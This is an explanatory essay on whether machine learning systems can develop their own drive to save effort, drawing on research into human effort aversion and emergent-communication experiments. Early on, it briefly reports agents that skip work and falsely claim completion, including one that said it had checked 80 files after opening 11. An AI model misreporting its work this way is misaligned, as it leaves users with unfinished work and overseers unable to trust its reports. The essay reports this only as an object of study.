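# Whether a machine learning system can have its own drive to save cognitive effort

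## The question and the terms it needs

People tend to avoid hard thinking when an easier option will do. A machine learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples and feedback instead of hand-written rules. It is an open question whether such a system can have a similar tendency, and whether the tendency could come from the system itself and not from the people who trained it. The systems in question are mostly large language models (LLMs), which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, and agents, which are LLMs connected to tools such as a web browser or a file system so that they can work through long tasks with little supervision.

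Two observations from 2026 seem to point in opposite directions. In April, Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer at the computer company Oxide, argued in *The peril of laziness lost* (2026) that LLMs lack the laziness that is a virtue in good programmers. In the sense he takes from Larry Wall's *Programming Perl*, laziness leads a person with limited time to work out a clean abstraction so as not to write and maintain the same thing over and over. "Work costs nothing to an LLM", Cantrill writes, and so a model will keep adding code to a bad design. His example is a website by Garry Tan, who had boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with LLMs. Another engineer examined the site and found that a single page load brought in several test harnesses, a demonstration app, a text editor and eight versions of one logo, one of them an empty file. This is only one example, and Tan's pride in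 volume could account for much of the bloat.

Meanwhile, users were complaining of the reverse. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports on agents that skip work, including one that claimed to have gone through 80 files after opening only 11. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that stop early and claim to have finished.

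These observations conflict less than they seem to. A programmer who is lazy in Cantrill's sense thinks harder now to save work later. The agents in the complaints simply do less now, and the same model could easily write far too much code and also leave 69 files unopened. But if work is no burden to a model, as Cantrill argues, it is unclear why a model would ever skip any.

### How training produces a model

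A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of such a model into stages, two of which matter here.

In pre-training, developers run an immense quantity of text through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network predicts each next token better. The quantity that the algorithm lowers is a loss:

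L = −Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over the training text. A quantity that training pushes down or up in this way is called a training objective. Nothing in this objective penalizes length or thinking. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, conclude that a long message takes a network no more "effort" than a short one. They argue that how much a model writes depends on how long the texts in its training data were and where the end-of-text markers fell.

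Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a scorer assigns it a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The training objective is now the expected reward. The scorer may be a second model that estimates what human raters would prefer, or an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests.

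A reward attaches to a whole output, so training can strengthen any habit that tends to raise the score, including habits of length. Galke and Raviv note that human raters judged longer answers more helpful, which pushed models towards writing more. A developer who wants shorter outputs can add a length penalty, a term that lowers the reward for longer ones. A trained model's learned goal, meaning what its behaviour is directed at, may differ from the objective that shaped it, so one cannot infer the goal from the formula alone.

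Since about 2024, developers have also trained models to write out their working before they answer. OpenAI counts this working in reasoning tokens, separately from the tokens of the visible answer, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*. Customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface cannot see these tokens but pay for them.

A riddle in the safety report shows how reasoning before answering can help. It describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then justifies that answer clue by clue. A reasoning model tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and correctly settles on the coffee bean.

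### Where a network can save effort

In a model, cognitive effort is the computation that the system can vary while it works. A person can choose how closely to attend to a sum, but a standard language model can't adjust its effort in this way within a single token. Nearly all current models are transformers, and a transformer applies a fixed number of layers to every token, as *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) notes. The token that completes "the capital of France is" goes through the same layers as the token that settles a difficult proof. The computation per token is only roughly constant, because each token also draws on the tokens before it, and a long text has more of them. If c is the average computation per token and n is the number of tokens, the total is about c × n, and the model's behaviour affects n much more than c.

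The remaining options are fairly coarse. A model can write fewer reasoning tokens or a shorter answer. It can take fewer steps with its tools when working as an agent. It can also pick the easy task when it has a choice, or abandon a hard one.

A model that writes less also does less computation, because each token it writes becomes input to another pass through its layers. Some problems need many steps, each depending on the last, and a fixed number of layers cannot always fit them into one pass. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) describes written reasoning as a way of moving repeated computation out of the network and into the text.

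Token counts are still an imperfect measure of effort. The model that answered "sugar cube" to the riddle wrote a fair amount after its answer, but that text could not have improved the answer. Reasoning tokens and the steps an agent takes to gather information it needs are better evidence of effort than the length of the final text.

The amount of effort can also depend on settings outside the model. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an effort setting; higher levels allow more thinking but take longer and use up more of the user's usage limit. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints in spring 2026 to three product changes, one of which lowered the default setting from high to medium. Lowering the default doesn't change the model's weights, so complaints that follow it are weak evidence about any disposition of the model.

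Some experimental networks do vary the computation inside a token. The routing method in *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* puts a soft gate on each layer's contribution and saves 14–23% of the operations at a loss of quality below 0.5%. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, built small transformers in which one block can run several times on each token, up to 6 times on most of their tasks and up to 14 on one, while a small extra network sets the number of passes. They trained these networks to minimise

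L = L_CE + γ L_C

where L_CE is the prediction error, L_C is a charge for computation and γ sets its weight. For each token the charge works out as

L_C = −H(q) + (log b) × E[d] + constant

where q is the network's probability distribution over the number of passes, H(q) is its entropy (how spread out it is), E[d] is the expected number of passes, and b is a number that the experimenters choose. With b above 1, every extra pass has a price. On a modular arithmetic task they used γ = 0.1 and b = 1.25, so raising the average by one pass added about 0.022 to the loss. Training then went through two phases. The networks first used more and more passes, often close to the maximum, while they learned the task; afterwards they cut back and kept their accuracy. So here is a network that learns to economise, with the price of effort sitting in plain view in its objective.

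For a synthetic language task in the same experiments, the team set b to 1, which removed the penalty per pass because log 1 is zero. The entropy term remained, and it favours spreading the choice over all depths, so training still discouraged the networks from always running the maximum number of passes. Even without the penalty, the networks gave more passes to harder tokens. The correlation between expected passes and the growth in possible readings of a sentence was 0.67 for one design and 0.46 for the other. Networks can therefore learn to match effort to difficulty without a penalty on effort, so thinking briefly about easy questions does not by itself show that a model has a drive to save effort.

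### Cost, drive and aversion

An effort cost is anything that makes more computation count against an option, either when the system chooses or when developers train it. Electricity use alone does not qualify. A company pays for every token its model writes, but that expense affects the model only if someone turns it into, for example, a length penalty or a limit on the number of steps. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whom Nolan interviewed, holds that developers do train models to solve problems without too much compute, for economic reasons. If he is right, Cantrill's remark is true of the bill, which someone else pays, but misleading about the training.

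A drive is a lasting disposition to bring about a kind of outcome across many situations. This definition concerns what a system does and leaves open whether it feels anything. Effort aversion is the drive to choose the less effortful option when other things are equal, or even when the result is somewhat worse. Suppose an agent can earn the same score by a route of 200 tokens or one of 2,000. Taking the short route once is very weak evidence of effort aversion, but the evidence is strong if the agent takes it in arithmetic, programming and drafting letters, and keeps taking it when the long route would score slightly better.

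### Three distinctions

Showing that a system has a drive does not settle whether the drive is its own, and arguments about this tend to conflate three separate questions.

One question is whether the system saves effort for its own sake. A person who does crosswords for pleasure is intrinsically motivated, while one who does them for prize money is extrinsically motivated. An agent that shortens its working to stay within a token limit has an extrinsic motivation, because it saves effort in order to finish the task. If it kept shortening its working after someone removed the limit, with nothing to gain by it, the motivation would start to look intrinsic.

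It is another matter where the signal that guides the system arises. A human rater's score is external to the model. A curiosity bonus, by contrast, is internal: it is an extra reward that the agent's own software computes while the agent explores. In a common version the agent keeps a model of the world, predicts what it will observe next, and receives a reward equal to its error,

r = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

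so that surprising places attract it. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, describe this surprise-based kind along with two others, which reward novelty and growing competence. In reinforcement learning all of these go by the name of intrinsic motivation, because the reward comes from inside the agent and does not depend on an assigned task. Yet a programmer wrote the formula, decided that surprise should count, and set how much.

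The remaining question is where the drive came from. A drive is supplied if some feature of training explains its presence, whether the objective, the data or another part of the procedure. It is self-initiated if the system's own activity produced it and no identifiable feature of training was selecting for it or demonstrating it. The curiosity bonus is plainly supplied. A candidate for a self-initiated drive has to be imagined. An agent might keep notes from one job to the next, and over some months the notes might build up into a settled practice of declining long jobs, although nothing in its training rewarded such a practice or contained an example of it.

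A goal can be learned without being self-initiated. Baldassarre and colleagues distinguish a robot's needs, which a designer wires in (the battery should stay charged), from its missions, which it learns (fruit should end up sorted into containers). Nobody programs a mission directly, but the robot learns it by following a criterion that the designer wired in to match what the user wants. The mission is therefore also supplied to the robot, though indirectly.

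Confusing these questions produces bad arguments both for and against a system having its own drive. A reward is not the agent's own just because the agent computes it, since where a signal is computed does not determine where the drive came from. A drive supplied by a programmer can also be intrinsic. For example, an agent might seek surprise for its own sake even if that disposition comes entirely from one line of code.

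### The supply thesis

The supply thesis is the claim that every efficiency drive in a learned system comes from its objectives and data. It has a weak form and a strong form, which need very different support.

The weak form is the empirical claim that every efficiency drive found so far came from the objective or the data. One well-documented exception would overturn it. Galke and Raviv come close to stating this claim. They find no "innate" pressure in language models to reduce effort, and they attribute the length of a model's output to its training data and to human feedback. They wrote in 2024 that training does not usually include a length penalty, which does not fit well with Bengio's 2026 account. The weak thesis still holds if training does include one, because a length penalty is another way of supplying the drive.

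According to the strong form, any efficiency drive in any learned system necessarily comes from its objectives and data. Examples alone cannot establish this. It needs an argument from what learning is, and a single counterexample is enough to refute it, even one that is merely possible. The thesis also risks becoming empty, because if "objectives and data" is read broadly enough to include everything that ever affected the weights, it is true by definition and uninformative about machines in particular.

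Whether either form holds depends on where efficiency drives can come from. There are five candidates.

- A cost in the objective. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and every token costs 0.0001. Another thousand tokens of reasoning then cost 0.1, and they pay only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. Training on that reward favours stopping once further thought adds less.
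- Imitation of human text. People cut corners in writing, put "and so on" where a list should continue, and complain about dull jobs. A network that learns to predict such text can reproduce the habits, with no price on its own computation anywhere.
- Side effects of the training method. Developers might train a model hard against getting stuck in loops, and the model might then also drop tasks that merely feel repetitive to a human observer. A drive of this kind is supplied, because training explains it, although nobody asked for it. It also strains the wording of the supply thesis, since the explanation may lie in the procedure more than in the objective or the data.
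- Planning under a limited budget. An agent with 100 steps and three tasks has reason to skimp on one of them. This thrift is extrinsic, and it ought to vanish when somebody lifts the budget.
- The system itself, as with the imagined agent and its notes.

An investigator can look for the first four directly, by inspecting the reward, searching the data, varying the procedure or removing the limit. The case for the system itself has to rest largely on ruling out the others, which is hard to do from outside for commercial models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how developers build most advanced models, so an outsider who finds no length penalty behind a lazy agent may have missed one that the developer didn't disclose.

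## Why mental effort is costly to people

Psychologists have studied how people save effort for much longer than anyone has studied it in machines, so the human research is the natural standard of comparison. It also shows how many other explanations an experimenter must rule out before concluding that someone is avoiding effort itself.

### Laws of least effort

The psychologist Clark Hull stated a "law of less work" in 1943. It predicts that an animal or a person will gradually learn to choose the less laborious of two actions that have brought the same reward equally often. In *Human Behavior and the Principle of Least Effort* (1949), the linguist George Zipf proposed the broader principle that people try to minimise their total work, including the work that a choice made now will cause them later. His principle therefore covers both ordinary laziness and the far-sighted laziness that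 Cantrill admires in programmers.

Hull was writing about physical work. Later psychologists and economists assumed that the same law held for thinking, and by the 1980s some of them described people as "cognitive misers". But Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, found no direct experimental test of the assumption. People were known to rely on rough shortcuts when making judgements, but a shortcut also saves time and may prevent mistakes, so a proper test had to separate the effect of effort from the effects of time and mistakes.

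### The demand selection task

In the first experiment by Kool and colleagues, 43 people chose between two on-screen decks of cards on each of 500 trials. The chosen card showed a coloured digit. Participants had to say whether a blue digit was less than five or whether a purple digit was even. Switching between these judgements takes cognitive control, the capacity to hold a rule in mind and act on it against a more automatic response. In one deck, the colour matched the previous card's colour 90% of the time, so the judgement rarely changed, while in the other it matched only 10% of the time. The experimenters did not tell participants about this difference.

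Participants chose the easier deck on 68% of trials on average, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. A wish to leave early can't explain this, because the experimenters had told everyone that the session would last an hour however fast they worked. Avoiding mistakes doesn't fully explain it either, because the fourteen participants who made errors at a higher rate on the easier deck still chose it on 80% of trials. People were probably not just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, since another twelve denied having noticed any difference between the decks, even after hearing what it was, and still chose the easier one 71% of the time.

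The preference also appeared in arithmetic. When 16 people chose between checking subtractions that required carrying a digit and ones that did not, they took the simpler kind 73% of the time. None of them showed a significant preference for carrying.

The harder option in these experiments also took longer on each trial, so people might have avoided it just to save time. To test this, the team designed a game in which the easy choice was the slower one. Players could win by either filling or clearing a board of 88 squares, usually four pieces at a time. The colour of the pieces determined which key added pieces and which removed them, so changing goals meant reversing the rule. In most games the number of pieces suddenly changed, so a player who had been filling the board might find it almost empty. When changing goals would have won the game sooner, players kept the old goal in 43% of cases.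 At the start of a game, when they had no old goal to abandon, they picked the slower goal only 34% of the time.

Another group earned 1 or 10 cents for each game they completed. Their figures were 32% and 30%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If players had stuck to the old goal only because the old rule was fresh in their minds, a few cents should not have mattered. People in these experiments therefore show effort aversion, but they overcome it when paid.

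*What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measured how much reward people would give up to avoid mental effort. It used the N-back task, in which a person watches a sequence of items and reports when the current one matches the item N places earlier. People were willing to give up substantial reward to avoid the harder versions, and the amount rose steadily as the task demanded more memory.

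The preference is moderate, however. Even in Kool's experiments, most people kept drawing from both decks. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports an avoidance rate of 65% among 811 people on a similar task. *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* found a rate of about 87% with a different pair of tasks, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what people are choosing between. It may also depend on whether they notice the difference between the options. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* reports that several participants notice it, and provides some evidence that these participants avoid effort more.

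### Why thinking should cost anything

Climbing stairs uses energy that the body must replace, but it is less obvious what someone loses by judging numbers as odd or even. Psychologists have offered three main explanations.

#### A resource that runs down

Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998 that self-control draws on a limited store, an idea known as ego depletion. In 2007 Baumeister and others argued that the store was glucose. On this view, people avoid mental effort to conserve a limited fuel. As evidence for it, Kool and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse on a task after a demanding mental activity, such as controlling their emotions.

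The theory has since lost much of its support. Scott Young, reviewing the debate on his blog, describes ego depletion as a major casualty of psychology's replication crisis, in which many published results failed to hold up when other laboratories repeated the experiments. He also considers the glucose explanation wildly implausible. Two other findings are hard to reconcile with any physical store. Rewards can restore persistence, though they should not refill an empty store, and people's beliefs about willpower affect how well they perform. A defender could reply that people conserve a store that is low but not empty, and draw on it when the reward is large enough. This would save the theory but make it much harder to test, since conserving a store and simply being reluctant to work lead to the same behaviour.

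#### The next-best use of attention

In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) proposed that the feeling of mental effort reflects the opportunity cost of a task, not the depletion of a resource. The mental machinery for controlled thinking can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using it for one task means giving up others. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. Kurzban and colleagues argue that the mind continually compares such costs with the benefits of the current task, and that the resulting feeling of effort pushes a person to withdraw from it.

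In the model, as *Feeling the force* explains it, the alternative can be as ordinary as daydreaming, which is nearly always available and immediately pleasant. A hard memory task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so the hard task feels more effortful. The model also explains fatigue without assuming that effort uses up a fuel. If a task continues while its reward stays fixed, the balance of cost and reward gets worse, and people should start to put in less effort.

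This account easily explains why people avoid effort less when they are paid, since payment raises the benefit of the effort. Its distinctive prediction is that effort should feel less burdensome when nothing better is available. The claim about feelings has weaker support. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated their effort and discomfort during a demanding memory task, and changes in the two ratings correlated at only 0.46. Discomfort predicted their willingness to repeat the task, but felt effort did not. People may therefore be put off by something that usually accompanies effort rather than by effort itself.

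#### Limits on doing several things at once

Another group of theories explains mental effort by the structure of the mind. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* describes these theories as attributing the limit on control to a bottleneck, or to the small number of processing units available for it. Two tasks that need the same unit interfere with each other.

The delay that follows a change of task is direct evidence of such a limit. In one of Kool's experiments, 19 people took an average of 725 milliseconds to repeat a kind of judgement and 1,080 milliseconds to switch to the other kind. Those who slowed down more later avoided the switching deck more (a correlation of 0.54), which might suggest that people avoid what they find hard. In the sample of 811, however, people with higher IQs avoided demand slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), which doesn't fit that idea well.

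A limit of this kind explains why controlled thinking is scarce, but not why someone should dislike using it when no other task is competing. The opportunity-cost account fills this gap by assigning a value to the scarce capacity. The two are therefore better seen as parts of one explanation than as competitors, while the depletion theory makes the separate claim that mental effort uses up a fuel. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines all three with a fourth factor, a gradual weakening of the processing units as they work. Researchers still do not agree on why effort is aversive.

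### The expected value of control

Whatever the source of the cost, a person still has to decide how hard to try. In 2013 Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen published a theory of this decision, the expected value of control. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes it as a theory of whether, where and how much control a person applies. In simplified form, the value of applying control at intensity u is

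EVC(u) = Σ P(outcome | u) × V(outcome) − C(u)

P is the probability of each outcome given that much control, V is what the outcome is worth, and the sum is the expected payoff. C is the cost of the control, which rises with u. According to the theory, a person chooses the intensity with the highest EVC.

In an invented example, a proofreader earns $10 if a page has no mistakes left, and nothing otherwise. She can work at five levels of effort, u, from 0 (a glance) to 4 (every line read several times). Her cost in dollars is C(u) = k × u², where k reflects how costly she finds concentration. The last four columns of the table give the expected payoff minus the cost for four values of k.

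| Level u | Chance of success | Expected payoff | k = 0 | k = 0.10 | k = 0.25 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 70% | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.60 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 80% | 8.00 | 8.00 | 7.10 | 5.75 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 85% | 8.50 | 8.50 | 6.90 | 4.50 | −7.50 |

If concentrating is no burden to her, she should work at level 4, because even a small gain in accuracy is worth having. As this burden rises, the best level falls to 3 at k = 0.10, 2 at k = 0.25 and 1 at k = 1. Her skill and pay are the same throughout, so only the burden changes her choice. Better pay can raise the best level. At k = 1, doubling the fee to $20 moves it from 1 to 2.

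Effort must also raise the chance of success to be worthwhile. If her chance were 50% at every level, level 0 would be the best choice however large the fee, as long as effort had any cost. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* reports two studies in which, as the theory predicts, people performed best when they expected both a higher reward and a stronger link between their effort and getting it.

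The formula does not specify where C comes from, and an observer may not be able to infer C from choices alone. A proofreader who settles for level 1 might find concentration very costly, care little about the fee, or believe that further checking is useless. To measure the cost, an experimenter has to hold the payoffs and chances constant, as Kool and colleagues tried to do.

### When people choose effort

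Many people do crosswords or Sudoku in their free time, even though these take mental effort. *The Effort Paradox* (2018), by Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola, argues that effort is both costly and valued.

Kool and colleagues defend the law of least effort by comparing the crossword player to a weight lifter. For both, the effort is a real drawback, but a reward such as a sense of mastery outweighs it. This could make the law impossible to refute, since one can always imagine a hidden reward. They reply that the law can still be tested when an experimenter equalises the other rewards, and their own experiments support it.

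Some apparent cases of effort seeking may also involve less effort than they seem to. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people strongly preferred the easy task, but some occasionally chose the difficult one, especially as the possible reward grew. How much the difficult task actually slowed them down helped to predict these choices. Other cases are harder to explain this way. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* reports that a quarter of participants kept sorting numbers even when it earned them no extra money. Asked why, participants mentioned finding the sorting interesting, wanting to stay in practice and not wanting to sit waiting with nothing to do.

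*Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?* (Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht, 2023) reports 12 studies that tested this last motive. In one task, people saw four digits and added 3 to each, so that 1729 became 4052. In a pilot, people chose this task over adding 1 only 39% of the time, which fits the usual finding that people avoid effort. But when the alternative was a blank screen with the words "do nothing", they chose adding 3 about 60% of the time in one study and 58% in a second.

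However, people chose adding 1 no more often than doing nothing, and in one study slightly less often. They also weren't only avoiding the blank screen. In two studies, people could either do the Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, or watch the computer do it. They chose to do it themselves 63% and 67% of the time.

Across all 12 studies, the average preference for effort was small, and it disappeared when Wu and colleagues used looser rules for excluding participants. These rules mattered because 780 people admitted to doing something else during the online sessions. The longer a session lasted, the more often people chose to do nothing. In the only laboratory study, with 39 people and 100 trials, participants chose the Stroop task just 40% of the time. There is good evidence that people do not reliably avoid effort when the alternative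 is doing nothing, but much weaker evidence that they prefer effort.

The opportunity-cost account predicts roughly this result, because a person who gives up a blank screen gives up almost nothing, so effort should be only slightly aversive. But doing nothing is itself unpleasant. People may have found effort as aversive as usual and still preferred it to boredom.

People also differ in how they choose between tasks. In *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making*, only about 20% of participants chose according to how demanding the options were. A similar share chose according to a ranking of the types of task, regardless of difficulty. A group can therefore prefer the easier option on average even if many of its members are not choosing by effort.

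### Where the aversion comes from

Experience changes how unpleasant people find effort. In 1992 the psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed that effort repeatedly followed by reward takes on some of the reward's appeal and so becomes less unpleasant, an effect he called learned industriousness. In 1983 he and Fred Masterson had reported that people required to work hard persisted longer afterwards and cheated less. Clay and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about mental effort in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022). This evidence suggests that people who receive external rewards for effort can come to value it for its own sake.

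Experience matters in other animals too. In *Worth the work?*, Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz (2023) let two rhesus monkeys choose between rewards that required different amounts of physical effort. Judging by the monkeys' choices, how much effort counted against a reward depended on how much effort they had made before. The study had only two animals, and pulling against a load is different from thinking, but the result suggests that even a basic aversion to effort is relative to what an animal is used to.

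None of these experiments shows that the aversion is entirely learned. Other animals also avoid unnecessary physical work, so people probably inherit some of the tendency, which would make evolution its outside source. The evidence is less direct for mental effort, because most of the experiments involve only humans, and adults have decades of experience before they are tested. The most plausible view is that people inherit a readiness to find controlled thinking unpleasant, and that rewards and habits then strengthen or weaken this aversion.

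According to the three explanations, the aversion to mental effort may conserve fuel, free attention for a better use, or keep tasks from interfering with one another. People can avoid effort without having any of these purposes in mind. The participants who chose the easier deck believed they would stay for an hour either way, and some did not know it was easier. A drive to save effort can therefore exist because saving effort is usually useful, and still operate when a person has no particular use for what it saves.

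## Neural networks trained with no cost for effort

People already have an aversion to mental effort when they enter the laboratory, so no experimenter can watch a person learn a task without that aversion. An experimenter can train a neural network with no penalty for effort, because the experimenter writes every term of the training objective. Large language models are poor subjects for such a test because they have learned from human text and their developers disclose little about the rewards. The cleanest evidence comes from much smaller networks that start with random weights, never see human language, and have to invent a code to succeed at a game.

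### A game for two networks

The philosopher David Lewis described the signalling game in 1969. A speaker sees an object and sends a message to a listener, who sees only the message and has to work out what the object was. The symbols have no meanings fixed in advance.

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had two neural networks play a version of this game. Both were LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one symbol at a time.

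1. The speaker received one of 1,000 inputs. Some inputs were far more common than others, as words are in a natural language. The most common came up in 13% of rounds and the rarest a thousand times less often.
2. The speaker produced symbols from a fixed alphabet until it produced an end marker. If it had not stopped after 29 symbols, the program added the marker, so no message was longer than 30.
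3. The listener read the whole message and gave each of the 1,000 inputs a probability.
4. Training adjusted both networks to lower the loss L = −log p(correct input).

This loss does not depend on message length, so a message of three symbols and a message of thirty have the same loss if the listener guesses equally well from both.

Messages of up to three symbols would have been enough for the 1,000 inputs, since an alphabet of 40 symbols, one of them the end marker, allows 1 + 39 + 1,521 = 1,561 different messages of that length. The most efficient code gives the shortest messages to the most common inputs. Human languages also tend to use short forms for common words, which Zipf explained by his principle of least effort.

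The networks instead gave the most common inputs the longest messages, and nearly all their messages were close to the limit of 30. Chaabouni and colleagues call this an anti-efficient code. The table gives the mean message length, weighted by how often each input occurred. "Random typing" is a code made by typing at random without using the same message twice.

| Symbols in the alphabet | Best possible code | Random typing | Trained networks |
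|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.55 | 7.56 | 26.98 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 11.27 | 26.73 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 21.30 | 29.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 29.67 | 29.98 |

For comparison, the thousand most common English words have a weighted mean length of 3.68 letters. With 1,000 symbols, the link between frequency and length disappeared because almost every message was the maximum length. The figures cover only runs in which the networks learned to communicate with over 99% accuracy, an average of 25 out of every 48 runs.

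### Why the messages grew

Chaabouni and colleagues checked whether the speaker had a built-in bias towards long messages. Untrained speakers chose every symbol, including the end marker, with equal probability, exactly like the monkey. The five-symbol row of the table is therefore the clearest evidence that training lengthened the messages, because a random speaker with so few symbols stops early, and training still raised the average from about 8 symbols to 27.

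The listener seems to be the cause. The team fed several kinds of message to 50 untrained listeners and measured how far apart the listeners' internal states were. Messages from trained speakers produced the most widely separated states, so even an untrained listener can tell them apart more easily. Human words did poorly on this measure. However, the test compares whole codes, and the networks' messages differed from the others in more than length. For example, they often repeated one symbol many times.

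In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) repeated the game with 40 symbols and replaced each symbol of a message in turn with a random one to see which replacements changed the listener's guess. Messages averaged 29.6 symbols, but only about 3.3 of these, all at the end, had any effect. Yet accuracy during training became high only once messages had grown beyond about 25 symbols. Long messages probably helped the two networks find a working code, and then stayed long because nothing in the loss penalized length.

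Their figures also show that the reversal of Zipf's pattern was slight. Mean message length was 29.6 symbols when every input counted equally and 29.9 when common inputs counted for more, a statistically clear difference of only about a third of a symbol. The much larger effect was that almost every message was ten times as long as it had to be.

People behave similarly when longer messages take no extra effort. Chaabouni and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Kanwal and others in which people using an artificial language preferred longer messages under this condition, because these were easier for a partner to tell apart. This suggests that people and networks differ more in whether producing a message takes effort than in how they would behave if it took none.

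### Charging for length

If the missing cost explains the long messages, adding one should shorten them. Chaabouni and colleagues changed the loss to

L′ = L + α × |m|

where |m| is the number of symbols in the message and α is the price of each. With 40 symbols and α = 0.5, the weighted mean length fell from 29.40 to 7.22. Common inputs now got shorter messages than rare ones, as in human languages, although the code was still about twice as long as English.

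At α = 0.5, this penalty adds 15 to the loss for a 30-symbol message. A listener that ignored every message and guessed from the inputs' frequencies alone would have an average loss of about 5.2. A pair of networks that kept its long messages would therefore do worse than a pair that hardly communicated.

Training also took longer and failed more often as the penalty α rose. In the 1,000-symbol version, the code came close to the best possible one at α = 1, but the networks never learned to communicate at higher values. Early in training, every symbol is already penalized but the listener can't yet use any of them, so saying almost nothing gives the lowest loss.

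Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, question whether a loss without a length term is neutral in the first place. They prove that training on it is equivalent to assuming beforehand that all possible messages are equally likely. Each extra symbol multiplies the number of possible messages by 39 (for an alphabet of 40), so this assumption makes the longest messages by far the most likely. With a penalty, the assumed probability of length k becomes

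P(k) ∝ exp((log 39 − α) × k)

which favours short messages only if α is above log 39, or about 3.7. This can't be the main explanation, because Chaabouni's penalty of 0.5 was far below that value and still cut the messages to a quarter of their length. Ueda and Taniguchi themselves offer it as an additional interpretation and not as a rebuttal. It remains a useful warning that an objective can favour long outputs even though nobody wrote a term for length into it.

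### A lazy speaker and an impatient listener

Rita and colleagues wanted networks that would communicate about as briefly as people do. They made two changes, which they named laziness and impatience, and tested each alone.

The lazy speaker pays for length, but only once communication works. Its price per symbol is

α = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10

which comes to about 0.0009 at 90% accuracy, 0.06 at 99% and 0.1 at 100%. The networks can therefore experiment freely with long messages before they have to shorten them.

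The impatient listener has to guess the input after every symbol instead of only at the end of the message. Its loss is the average over all these guesses, so a message that identifies the input early gives a lower loss.

| Speaker | Listener | Mean length | Where the useful symbols are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 29.6 | At the end |
| Lazy | Ordinary | Close to 30 | At the end |
| Ordinary | Impatient | About 20 | At the start |
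| Lazy | Impatient | 5.5 | At the start |

Penalizing long messages had almost no effect on its own. With an ordinary listener, the useful symbols come at the end of a message, so shortening it lowers accuracy. The penalty depends on accuracy, so it then falls to almost nothing.

Impatience alone moved the useful symbols to the front and gave common inputs shorter messages, but it left a long tail of padding. This may be partly because the loss is averaged over all the symbols in a message. If the listener's loss is 5 after the first symbol, 2 after the second and 0 from then on, a three-symbol message has an average loss of 7/3, or 2.3. Adding seventeen useless symbols to the end lowers the average to 7/20, or 0.35. It is less clear why the messages stopped at about 20 symbols, which Rita and colleagues call surprising.

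With both changes, the mean length fell to 5.5, about the same as the average for four human languages but well above the best possible 3.0. Because impatience puts the useful symbols first, laziness can cut the rest without harm.

Rita and colleagues conclude that a pair of networks needs both constraints to be this efficient. That holds for their way of introducing the penalty, but Chaabouni's networks, which had an ordinary listener and a constant penalty from the start, also came to use much shorter messages. More runs failed with this simpler method, whereas all six of Rita's runs, which had different random starting weights, succeeded.

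### Economy that nobody charged for

Two other studies report something like effort-saving in networks trained with no penalty for effort. They are the best available challenge to the idea that networks save effort only when their training objective requires it.

*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) describes a game between two neural networks, a speaker and a listener. The speaker saw a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits. The listener saw only some of the digits and had to recover the whole number with the help of a one-symbol message from the speaker. The speaker could have sent all eight digits every time, because it had 1,024 symbols available and the loss did not penalize extra information. In successful runs, though, its messages carried little more information than the listener lacked. When three digits were missing,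 the speaker sent close to three bits.

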